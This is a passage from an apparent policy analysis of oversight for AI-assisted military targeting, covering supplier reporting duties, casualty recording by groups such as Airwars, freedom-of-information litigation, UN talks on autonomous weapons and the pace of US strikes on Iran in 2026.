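The record does not show that such limits work, however. Google left Maven and Palantir took its place. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, which had reportedly already moved its data. Anthropic held to its terms and lost the customer, while OpenAI and xAI supplied the same department. In each case the restricted activity could continue with another company's product. A limit would hold only if every capable supplier kept to it, which is also when the democratic objection would be strongest.

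These disputes were more useful as a source of information. Google's employees told the public about a programme that few people had heard of. The Anthropic litigation put the Pentagon's emails, contract demands and reasoning on the public record, which Congress had not managed to do. But overseers should not have to rely on disputes between suppliers and their customers to get this information.

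### Information for overseers without a veto for firms

A legislature could require suppliers to share what they know while leaving every decision about use with the state. Suppliers would send the same material to the department and a cleared overseer at the same time.

| Function | What the supplier provides | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Every test of a version before delivery, including the ones it failed | Whether to accept the version, with written reasons if it failed |
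| Change notices | What changed in a new version and which results got worse | Whether the change needs a new legal review |
| Refusal list | Kinds of request the model is trained to decline | Which refusals to accept before signing |
| Usage logs | Software that records requests on government computers | Who may read the logs, including an inspector |
| Incident reports | Faults found anywhere, including by other customers | Whether to suspend, restrict or continue use |
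| Old versions | A working copy of each version supplied | When an investigator may rerun it |

Claude Gov already had something close to the fourth row. Its monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic did not receive the scores. An inspector general with access to such scores could pick out the requests most worth examining without the company learning anything about operations.

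Suppose a supplier discovers that its latest model sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates Persian, so that "the launchers are not here" becomes "the launchers are here". Under Memorandum 11 the supplier is not allowed to switch the model off, but it could tell the command and the overseer the same day. The command could return to the previous version, stop using the new one for translation, or keep using the new one and record why. If a strike later killed civilians because of a mistranslated message, an investigator would know who had received the warning and when.

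None of this conflicts with the memorandum, which restricts a supplier's power to interfere but does not restrict reporting. But a company might fear that the department would treat frank reports as a "pattern of conduct" and end its contracts. A statute should therefore forbid the department to penalise a supplier for a required report, and override any confidentiality clause that would keep such a report from a cleared overseer. Employees need protection too. US law protects defence contractors' employees who report serious wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but it largely exempts work for the intelligence agencies, where some of the data behind a target nomination originates.

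Suppliers also have reasons to hide bad news, since a failed test can lose them a sale. The Pentagon's own testers would need to check suppliers' results, and a false or missing report should carry a penalty. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such a duty would work only if the forces also had to report failures to the suppliers, because a company that cannot see how the forces use its model on a classified network will not learn of most failures on its own.

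## What civil society networks contribute

Much of what the public knows about AI-assisted strikes comes from bereaved families, reporters, researchers and rights groups, none of whom can see classified files or compel commanders to answer questions. At home, they can often act on their own. Local campaigners prompted the audit of predictive policing in Los Angeles, Google employees pressured the company into leaving Project Maven, and rights groups have testified to Congress. In a foreign war, the victims and the attacking government are in different countries, so these groups depend much more on one another.

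### How the parts depend on one another

No single source was enough to piece together the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the Iraqi student killed in February 2024. The Pentagon had admitted one civilian casualty from that night's strikes, and Airwars identified him as al-Rawi. His family supplied photographs and the letter of condolence, but they had no way of knowing about the software, which a US official had discussed without mentioning any victims.

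Other cases need more kinds of help, and each kind depends on the rest.

| Part of the network | What it supplies | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Local witnesses and reporters | Names, times, pictures and accounts | A safe way to preserve and publish them |
| Casualty recorders | A graded list of incidents | Local accounts and official strike data |
| Technical researchers | Exact locations, types of weapon, knowledge of the software | Images from the site, leaked or published documents |
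| Lawyers | Information requests, lawsuits and complaints | Clients, and evidence a court will accept |
| Campaign coalitions | Proposals for rules, and pressure on governments | Documented cases and a state willing to sponsor a text |
| Humanitarian bodies | Legal expertise and confidential talks with armed forces | The trust of all sides |

Civil society networks can also spread mistakes. Marijan (2026), in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, describes al-Rawi as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Airwars had put a question mark in its headline because officials never confirmed AI's role in this particular strike, but others repeated the story with less doubt.

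During the Iran war, three organisations divided the work. Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA) had contacts inside the country, Airwars had experience of recording casualties, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) knew the policy debate. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (Connet, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) brought their findings together. According to CIVIC's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), HRA recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths from US and Israeli air strikes between 28 February and 23 March, including at least 217 children. Airwars documented at least 130 separate incidents in the same period.

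HRA later extended its record to 8 April and listed 12,798 attacks, using 177 sources that included its network in the country. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* (2026) warns that the list covers only what HRA could document and verify.

### From a first report to a published estimate

Airwars has used broadly the same method for more than a decade, in more than ten conflicts. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) separates the work of finding sources from the work of judging them:

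1. A researcher finds a claim that a strike harmed civilians at a particular place and time.
2. The researcher searches social media and local news, in the local language, for everything else about that event, then archives it all under one code. Airwars calls the incident "researched".
3. A second team writes a summary, counts the dead and injured, records whom the sources blame, and works out the location.
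4. The assessment goes through at least three rounds of review before Airwars publishes it.
5. Airwars revises the entry if new information appears.

Suppose a missile hits a block of flats at night. A neighbour posts a video and says five civilians died. A local news page also reports five, then raises its figure to nine the next morning. Airwars uses the latest figure from each source, so it publishes a range of five to nine deaths. It adds people missing under the rubble only if a source says they have died.

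Airwars treats victims as civilians unless a source indicates otherwise. Its *Methodology note* (2023) on Gaza explains that if one source calls the only person killed a shopkeeper and another calls him a fighter, the minimum count is zero for both civilians and fighters.

When a report names a school as the site of a strike, researchers can easily find the school on a map, but the missile may have hit the house beside it. Airwars calls a location exact only if it can match pictures of the damage to satellite images. Otherwise it gives a nearby landmark, a street or a wider area.

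Finally, each incident receives a grade. Airwars' *Methodology* defines the main ones as follows.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A particular force has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and the force probably or certainly acted nearby that day |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces |
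| Discounted | Evidence indicates that the dead were fighters, that another force was responsible, or that no civilian came to harm |

The top grade depends on an admission, so it partly measures how candid an armed force is. A strike with 20 witnesses and a video is still graded "fair" as long as the attacker says nothing.

Airwars relaxed one requirement for Gaza, where people rarely name the Israeli military because they assume everyone knows who is bombing them. Airwars can grade an otherwise credible incident there as "fair" if a single source names the attacker, and a separate label shows how many sources did so. The change is sensible given how people speak, but a "fair" case in Gaza may have weaker evidence of responsibility than one elsewhere.

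The published range reflects disagreement between sources. It is not a statistical confidence interval, and all the sources may be wrong in the same direction. Families may hide a dead man's membership of an armed group, which would push the civilian count up, while unreported deaths push it down. The range can also be wide. Airwars estimates that the air war against Islamic State killed between about 8,000 and 13,000 civilians, according to Wilmot in the London Review of Books.

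A casualty record gives an investigator a date, a place and a list of victims to compare with the military's files, though it can't establish whether software chose the target. Hundreds of records together might also reveal a pattern worth checking, such as repeated strikes on family homes at night.

### How the count changed in Raqqa

Outside evidence changed the official count of civilians killed in the battle for Raqqa, the Syrian city that Islamic State treated as its capital. By mid-2018 the US-led coalition had admitted killing 23 civilians there during its four-month offensive in 2017. In June 2018 Amnesty International published an investigation based on visits to 42 strike sites and interviews with 112 residents. Its researchers traced what happened to four families who lost 90 relatives and neighbours between them.

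The coalition at first rejected the criticism. At the end of July it acknowledged killing another 77 civilians, most of them in cases that Amnesty had documented. Its count for the battle had more than quadrupled in under two months, although its own files had not changed. Its assessors now had detailed testimony tied to exact places, which gave them something to look for.

In April 2019, Amnesty and Airwars used their combined records to estimate that more than 1,600 civilians had died in Raqqa. The coalition had admitted 159 deaths by then. The battle ended about two months before Maven's models reached Syria, so the case is evidence about casualty recording, not AI.

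This kind of cooperation often fails. The coalition officially asked Airwars for help with particular incidents, including for coordinates. Documents released later indicated that many of these exchanges produced no results, according to Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022). Airwars had no way to make the coalition use the better evidence it could provide.

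### Asking for secret records

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a government for documents and sue if it refuses. One dispute, over the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, ended in a settlement. Congress set up the commission in 2018 to recommend policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington campaign group, none of the commission's full or working-group meetings in its first year were open to the public.

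EPIC asked for the commission's records, received no answer and sued in 2019. The government argued that the commission was exempt from the information law, but Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed that December. He likened the government's invitation not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child", according to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019). In 2020 he also held that the law on advisory committees applied, so the commission had to publish its papers without waiting for a request, Law & Crime reported.

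After the rulings, the commission had to open its meetings and hand over thousands of pages. The two sides settled in July 2021, a few months after the commission's final report, according to EPIC (2021). The rulings came early enough for outsiders to follow part of the work before the commission finalized its advice. However, the commission wrote recommendations and did not choose targets.

A request about Maven itself was much less successful. In March 2018 Sam Biddle, a reporter for The Intercept, asked the Pentagon for records of the project's use of Google technology. Almost a year later, the department replied that it had found about 5,000 pages and was withholding all of them. It relied mainly on a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information", such as an assessment of a base's weak points. A transparency advocate told The Intercept (2019) that relying on this law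 was "the path of least resistance" because it let an agency avoid reviewing the records in detail.

Biddle sued in 2023. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2024) found that the department had given the court almost no specific information about the pages. The department had argued that they would reveal its "approach" to developing AI, and Judge Timothy Kelly observed that an approach is not usually considered infrastructure. He did not order the release of any pages, but let the department try again to justify withholding them, provided it raised all its legal grounds at once. The order came six and a half years after the request, and no later ruling has surfaced.

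The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has used the same law to seek the National Security Agency's studies and plans for using AI. Officials had publicised those documents without releasing them, according to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024).

Requests for records of past strikes have made some US files public. Airwars reports that The New York Times has published more than 1,000 US civilian harm assessments and used a request to obtain 66 partly redacted pages of the inquiry into the 2021 Kabul strike. Airwars drew partly on these files for its finding that assessors ignored targeting technology.

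Civil society groups can expose gaps in oversight even when they lose a case. Airwars asked the British defence ministry how it had investigated a strike in Syria on 26 March 2018, the only one in the air war in which Britain accepts that it harmed a civilian. The coalition had concluded that the strike harmed no civilians, and Airwars found that it was missing from logs the ministry later released. A tribunal ruled that the ministry could withhold its documents, but the judges also said that having no published procedure for such investigations could "undermine public confidence", according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* (2026).

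Information laws therefore work better for policy papers, contracts and closed investigations than for live targeting files. They are also slow. If a reporter filed a request in March 2026 about the first strikes on Iran and waited as long as Biddle did for a first court ruling, the ruling would come in late 2032.

### How autonomous weapons reached the UN

Campaigners have put more effort into new international rules than into any other part of this work. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and it now has more than 300 member organisations. In 2014, states began to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat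 Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots, blames years of stalemate on states that used this rule to prevent progress.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been a more cautious ally of the campaign. It has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions and talks confidentially with armed forces, so governments find it harder to dismiss as a pressure group. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest. In October 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

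Supporters of a treaty then took the question to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Outside groups cannot propose one, so they needed a government to do it, and Austria led the sponsors. In the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament, the resolution passed by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. Russia voted against it each time. The United States supported it in 2023 and 2024 but opposed it in 2025.

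The requests became more demanding. The first resolution asked for a report on governments' views, and the second asked for consultations open to every state. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such resolutions are not binding, but they make it difficult for opponents to claim that only activists support the demand.

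Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the weapons convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's report set out elements of a possible instrument but left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. The campaigners wanted the convention's review conference, which meets every five years, to turn these elements into a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

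The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November after a night of talks. More than 100 states favoured a treaty. Russia dragged out the proceedings and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form.

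Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

After discussing the subject for more than a decade, states have now agreed to draft a text, which is a small advance. But the same states can block that text in 2028, because the new mandate does not weaken the consensus rule.

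Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argues that treaties can work without the major powers. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026), she cites the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Willing states negotiated both outside the UN, and she says major powers eventually followed their norms. The treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. It is also much harder for an inspector to establish whether a drone's software can attack without an operator than to count mines in a warehouse.

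### Which talks reach decision support

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, but two other processes cover them.

In December 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in general, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later, resolution 80/58 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to outside groups as well as governments. Human Rights Watch used its briefing for the meeting to concentrate on decision support, and left autonomous weapons to the treaty campaign. Besides its proposed moratorium, it asked states to:

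- explain in their own military doctrine how they would keep AI from lowering the standard of civilian protection;
- develop common good practice for testing, legal review, audits and reviews after an attack;
- give victims an accessible way to seek a remedy.

These were requests to a meeting that existed to exchange views, not to negotiate. No major military power has adopted the moratorium.

The other process is a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the text from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Human Rights Watch also criticises the summits' language, because talk of "responsibility" can obscure duties states already have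 under international law.

| Process | Covers decision support | Result in 2026 | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons convention | No | Two years to develop an instrument | To be decided |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | 163 states called for negotiations | No |
| Exchanges under resolution 80/58 | Yes | Discussion only | No |
| REAIM summit | Yes | 35 of 85 governments endorsed a declaration | No |

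Talks that include decision support have produced only voluntary texts, and the treaty talks leave it out. This is partly because the campaign against "killer robots" began in 2013, before most people had heard of AI-assisted target lists. "Killer robots" is also a much easier phrase to campaign on than "decision-support systems". A coalition that wanted to change this could ask for a separate text on decision records and reviews after strikes, which would not require states to agree on what counts as autonomous.

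### Bans, rules and seats at the table

The main groups campaigning on autonomous weapons disagree less than their slogans suggest. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC both want to prohibit some systems and restrict others. The Future of Life Institute, an American group, takes a similar position. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) calls for binding rules that require meaningful human control and cites the case for prohibiting weapons that target people.

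They differ more over decision support. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on AI-based targeting, while Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, proposes better training, more time for reviewers and documentation that would allow independent review. A moratorium would protect civilians sooner if governments accepted it, but they are more likely to adopt documentation because it lets armies keep their software. A group could reasonably campaign for both, but it has to decide how to divide its staff's time and what to concede in meetings.

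Megan Karlshoej-Pedersen of Airwars chairs or co-chairs civil society working groups that engage with the American, British and Dutch defence ministries, according to her biography in *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025). Meeting ministries directly can lead to practical changes, such as a form for reporting casualties, that a public campaign would not achieve.

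Civil society networks can also make a ministry look responsive while it changes little. After press and public pressure forced the Dutch government to acknowledge the civilian deaths in Hawija, Airwars was one of a small group of organisations that met regularly with the defence ministry. Airwars reported that when new allegations about the Dutch air campaign appeared, the minister still told parliament that an independent examination of the whole campaign was unnecessary. Organisations that advise a ministry in this way should be free to publish their recommendations and the ministry's replies.

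### Danger, money and unequal voice

The people who supply the first reports take the greatest risks. In Raqqa, citizen reporters secretly documented life under Islamic State as part of a group called Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently. Islamic State murdered several of them, including some who had fled to Turkey. In Iran, a resident who sends footage of a strike abroad can be accused of spying, while researchers in London can work from that footage in safety.

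The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* (2026) describes how documentation of one emergency fragments when attention moves to the next. In Iran, for example, Israel's bombing in June 2025 was followed by the state's killing of protesters in January 2026 and the start of the wider war the following month. Checking records also takes time, and in June 2026, more than two months after the last attacks in HRA's record, Airwars was still publishing findings from 1,000 incidents across 14 countries.

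Most of this work depends on donors, who may prefer to fund work on a war in the news rather than an archive of an old one. Airwars has received money from the Swedish Postcode Lottery for work on comparable casualty data. Such a grant is less open to political pressure than one from a government taking part in the war, but it still ends on a fixed date. Governments can also cut off money. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned three Palestinian rights groups for helping the International Criminal Court investigate Israelis, which made banks and American donors reluctant to deal with them.

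People in the places struck have much less say over how their evidence is used than the organisations that publish it. The joint brief on Iran thanks the Iranian civilians whose accounts made it possible, but its named authors work for HRA, CIVIC and Airwars. This may be unavoidable, because anonymity protects the witnesses, but it leaves others to decide which deaths to highlight and which policies to demand. Airwars gives families some control by letting them ask it to add a photograph to an entry or remove one, though a relative without internet access may never learn that the entry exists.

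Airwars' new source library involves a similar compromise. It lets other researchers see material on an incident before the full assessment is ready, but only if Airwars knows them and they keep the links private. The restriction reduces the chance that an unchecked claim will spread, but it also favours established organisations over small local groups that Airwars doesn't know.

Travel to Geneva is expensive, and a delegate who attends in person has more influence than a survivor who appears on video for five minutes. Funders could pay for travel, interpretation and legal help. They could also fund groups in affected countries directly, so those groups can set their own priorities.

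### Whether outsiders have the right to speak

Civil society organisations can only present evidence and arguments to governments, which then vote. Governments can fairly object that nobody elected these organisations, and a coalition of 300 groups may include many that agree with one another and few that represent soldiers or citizens who want a stronger army. This objection would be serious if the groups could veto a weapon or sign a treaty. Human Rights Watch says independent experts have clarified risks and policy options in the autonomous weapons talks, a contribution that does not depend on being elected.

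Western militaries publish more documents and allow lawsuits, so critics of Britain or the United States have more material than critics of Russia or China. An organisation that relied on the easiest evidence to get would seem to hold democracies to a stricter standard, which invites the charge of selectivity. In response, Airwars can point to its nine-year project on Russian actions in Syria, which covered 5,000 incidents and up to 25,000 civilian deaths, according to its *Research* page. Its work on the 2026 war includes harm in Israel and the Gulf states as well as Iran.

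Those projects are good evidence against a charge of simple bias. But recorders still miss more deaths where the state cuts off the internet or frightens witnesses. Recorded death totals are therefore not a sound basis for ranking armies unless the reader knows how easily people in each place could report a death.

Campaigners also have an incentive to use the most striking figure. Hehir says nearly 200 people died at the Minab school, while the main published counts range from just over 150 to about 175. The difference does not affect her argument, but it gives a hostile official an easy way to dismiss it. Casualty recorders are more useful to the campaign if they remain separate from it, publish their corrections, and keep cases in their records that turn out to favour the military.

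### Findings that an official body must take further

Civil society networks can often establish on their own that a strike happened, where it landed, who died and whether the official account is incomplete. They can also preserve evidence that a later government may want. In Raqqa, they persuaded the coalition to correct its count of civilian deaths.

Civil society networks can't find out which model version proposed a target, how long a reviewer looked at it or what the commander knew. These gaps matter legally as well as technically, because the law judges a commander on the information available before the attack. Airwars asked the law clinic at Utrecht University how the Airwars archive could help in legal proceedings, and received a memo in 2024 with recommendations on collecting evidence. A public archive is a starting point for a case, but the groups that maintain one cannot compel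 witnesses, order compensation or suspend software.

A legislature could connect the work of civil society recorders and official inspectors by giving outside reports a formal status. When a recorder submits a case with a date, a location and at least two independent sources, the command would have to register it under the recorder's incident code. An inspector with clearance would then search the strike logs and open the decision record for any match. Within a set time, perhaps 90 days, the command would accept the report, reject it or explain what was still missing. If the command rejected the report, it would have to list the dates and areas the inspector had searched, so that the recorder could tell if the inspector had looked in the wrong town.

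The inspector could also start from the force's decision records and look for matching reports of deaths, a search that neither the force nor the recorders could do alone. If the records showed that one faulty data source had contributed to 40 strikes, the inspector could ask recorders for any reports of deaths near the strike sites, mixing in other locations to avoid revealing which ones the force had attacked.

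Any such arrangement has to protect the people who come forward. A witness who sends coordinates to a foreign military may look like a spy to whoever controls the town, and a victim's relative may fear that the military will use their phone number for intelligence. The law should let casualty recorders withhold names and forbid the military from using anything in their reports to find new targets.

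## Keeping oversight in step with adoption

An inspector can match reports of deaths with a force's strike logs only if the inspector can keep up with the number of strikes. Critics of military AI often say that adoption is outrunning legal and ethical judgement. Outsiders can measure two parts of this vague claim, which are the years between a tool's first use and the first rule written for it, and the number of strikes for each person who reviews or investigates them.

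### From first use to first rule

| Tool | First known use | First law or ban aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| PredPol in Santa Cruz | 2011 | City ban, June 2020 |
| Maven's image recognition in combat | December 2017 | None; senators introduced bills from May 2026 |
| Language models on the Maven platform | After November 2024 | None; the same bills would cover some uses |

Santa Cruz banned PredPol about nine years after its police began using it. Congress has had about as long to pass a law on software that nominates targets, and has not done so. President Biden issued rules on national security AI in 2024, almost seven years after Maven's first combat trials, and the Trump administration has since rescinded them. But oversight can begin before a system is used. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, five years before Maven existed, and the ethics committee in the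 West Midlands reviewed a violence-prediction model before police had used it on anyone.

The gap is narrower than the table suggests, because the law of armed conflict applied to Maven from its first day. Secrecy explains part of the delay, since voters cannot press for rules on uses they do not know about.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

On the first day of the war, US forces struck over 1,000 targets and Israel struck more than 750 others, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Just Security gives a similar US figure for the same 24 hours, but for targets selected rather than struck.

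The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a different figure under oath, saying that over 2,000 munitions were sent to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that he credited the strikes to the Maven Smart System and praised the efficiency that Grok had added. The government had a reason to stress how much the software had helped. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres, and in June 2026 the Justice Department responded that the lawsuit threatened the power supply for military AI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*. The filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

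The White House reported more than 13,000 US targets over the whole 38-day campaign, according to Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury*. The Israeli military reported about 4,000, according to The Jerusalem Post. Together that is about 17,000 targets in what Airwars' *U.S. Forces* page calls the 40-day war.

The sum is only approximate because "target" has no fixed meaning. The Israeli military could count an entire base as one target, and it carried out some 10,800 attacks on 4,000 targets with about 6,700 components. CSIS cites Pentagon officials who put the joint total above 15,000 by the fourteenth day, and estimates that Israel accounted for more than half. That is hard to reconcile with a final Israeli total of 4,000 unless the officials were counting buildings or attacks. An overseer comparing two campaigns should first choose a unit, ideally the individual aim point that a reviewer approves.

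The US and Israel said they hit about 4,000 targets in the first four days of their campaign in Iran, more than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months against Islamic State, according to WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*. Airwars puts the coalition's six-month total at just over 3,000, or about 17 a day. US forces alone averaged about 340 a day in Iran, 20 times the coalition's rate.

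Over roughly the same period, Central Command's team checking for civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. If it had still had ten, each would have been responsible for about 1,300 targets during the campaign.

### How much of the pace AI caused

None of these figures shows how much of the speed came from AI. The first day's targets came from a list that Central Command had built over decades, so analysts had found many of them long before they used language models. The pace picked up between the seventh and tenth days because Iran's air defences had weakened. US aircraft could fly with few limits and drop bombs costing under $100,000 each instead of firing missiles costing about $3.5 million each.

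After the tenth day the US settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this to aircraft maintenance, crew rest, and probably a shortage of new targets once the original list ran down. In the last two weeks the average was 273 a day, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). If the software really generated about 1,000 targets a day, as the US is said to claim, either aircraft availability limited the strikes or reviewers rejected many of the proposed targets, and the public figures don't show which.

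An overseer could separate the software's effect on the pace of strikes from other causes by checking the force's records for target nominations per analyst, and the share of nominations that ended in a strike, before and after the force introduced the software. If nominations per analyst rose tenfold while the share that ended in a strike stayed the same, the software probably did much to increase the pace.

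### How many investigators this pace requires

The number of investigators a campaign needs depends on its pace, whatever the reason for that pace. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 20 leads to a credible report of civilian harm and that each report takes 40 hours to assess.

- 17,000 targets over 40 days is 425 a day.
- One in 20 gives about 21 credible reports a day.
- At 40 hours each, they require 850 hours of work a day.
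- At eight hours a day per person, that is about 106 full-time assessors.

The last step assumes that the assessors work seven days a week. If they worked five, the force would need about 149 assessors. The United States would have to assess only its own strikes, which would take about 86 people working every day, or 120 working five days a week. One person working 40 hours a week would need twelve and a half years to assess the American strikes.

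One in 20 may be a reasonable guess for the share of strikes that would need an assessment. Airwars recorded 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries during the war, equal to about 6% of 17,000 targets, though its count includes harm from Iranian attacks. Using a much broader definition, Common Dreams reports that 77% of US attacks in the first 40 days harmed civilians or damaged civilian infrastructure. If every damaged road or power line required an assessment, the force would need about 15 times as many people. Forty hours is also too short for a hard case such as the school in Minab, on which the Pentagon has spent months.

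A smaller team of 33 people could complete all 850 assessments in six months, but the war lasted 40 days, so most of their findings would come too late to stop the same fault from killing someone else in that campaign.

### The policies that speed up adoption

US policy aims to speed up adoption. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy in which the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered the forces to become "AI-first". The strategy created seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

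The strategy openly states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It tells the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement.

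Its unclassified text requires measures of how quickly the forces deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions, but none of mistakes or civilian harm. Managers who must report on speed every month will find it easier to defend a rushed release than a delayed one. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI risk a funding review. In June, Memorandum 11 extended the push to adopt AI to the other national security agencies, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says fielded systems must also be robust and controllable.

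Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, applies the same approach to drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project is meant to prepare a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027 and to test what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which soldiers work directly with companies and frontline units control more of the money. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will add its own component command.

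Congress has some control over this plan. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command without a new law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its commander. The command would probably need legislation for its own budget and buying powers. The Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. Congress should be wary of granting that authority, because a command that exists to field robots quickly would help decide whether they are ready.

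The project's leaders may not wait for Congress. They wrote in a memo of 30 November that if Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The command deals mainly with unmanned vehicles, not target lists, but it will raise the same question about human attention. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes software, backed by a prize competition worth up to $100 million, that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet by voice or text. The developers aim to reduce the operator's workload. Even if they succeed, one person could still be responsible for more vehicles than anyone can watch.

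### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

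Maven fits this pattern fairly well. In 2018 it was a small project that sorted drone video, and Congress could have attached conditions to it with little difficulty. But few people then expected it to help choose targets for a whole war. By the autumn of 2026 the forces relied on it too widely for Congress to switch it off easily.

A force can reinstall an earlier version of its software in an afternoon, but it is much harder to rebuild the trained staff it lost by adopting the software. Once 20 people can do the work of 2,000, the rest move on or never learn it. A legislature that wants to be able to withdraw the software should require the force to keep enough trained staff to operate without it, and to practise doing so, even though the force would rather save the money.

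Collingridge's argument can also become an excuse for doing nothing early on. Some of the harm was predictable. Patriot crews who trusted an automated system shot down friendly aircraft 14 years before Maven began, so the Pentagon had good reason to worry about automation bias from the start. It could have learned more by running tests with planted errors, so its early ignorance of such problems was partly a choice.

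### The case for moving quickly

Supporters of fast adoption argue first that rivals will not wait. Toh and Ayoub report that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China and blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Hegseth draws a related lesson from the war in Ukraine, saying the advantage lies in adapting quickly rather than in any one type of drone. If a democracy spends three years certifying a tool that its enemy fields in three months, the delay may endanger its soldiers and the civilians they protect.

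They also say that special rules for AI would add paperwork but no new duties, because existing law already applies. A commander who attacks civilians commits the same crime whether the target came from a model or a paper map, and states remain responsible for what their forces do.

Better information could also spare civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The tool always checks the military's no-strike list, and users can add fresher sources, such as phone locations or reports from aid groups. Staff could not read thousands of such documents themselves during a fast campaign. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict sees promise in using AI for this work and for predicting how a bomb will damage water or power supplies.

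Delay can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, says restrictive rules once made the US pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asks. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take over 45 days.

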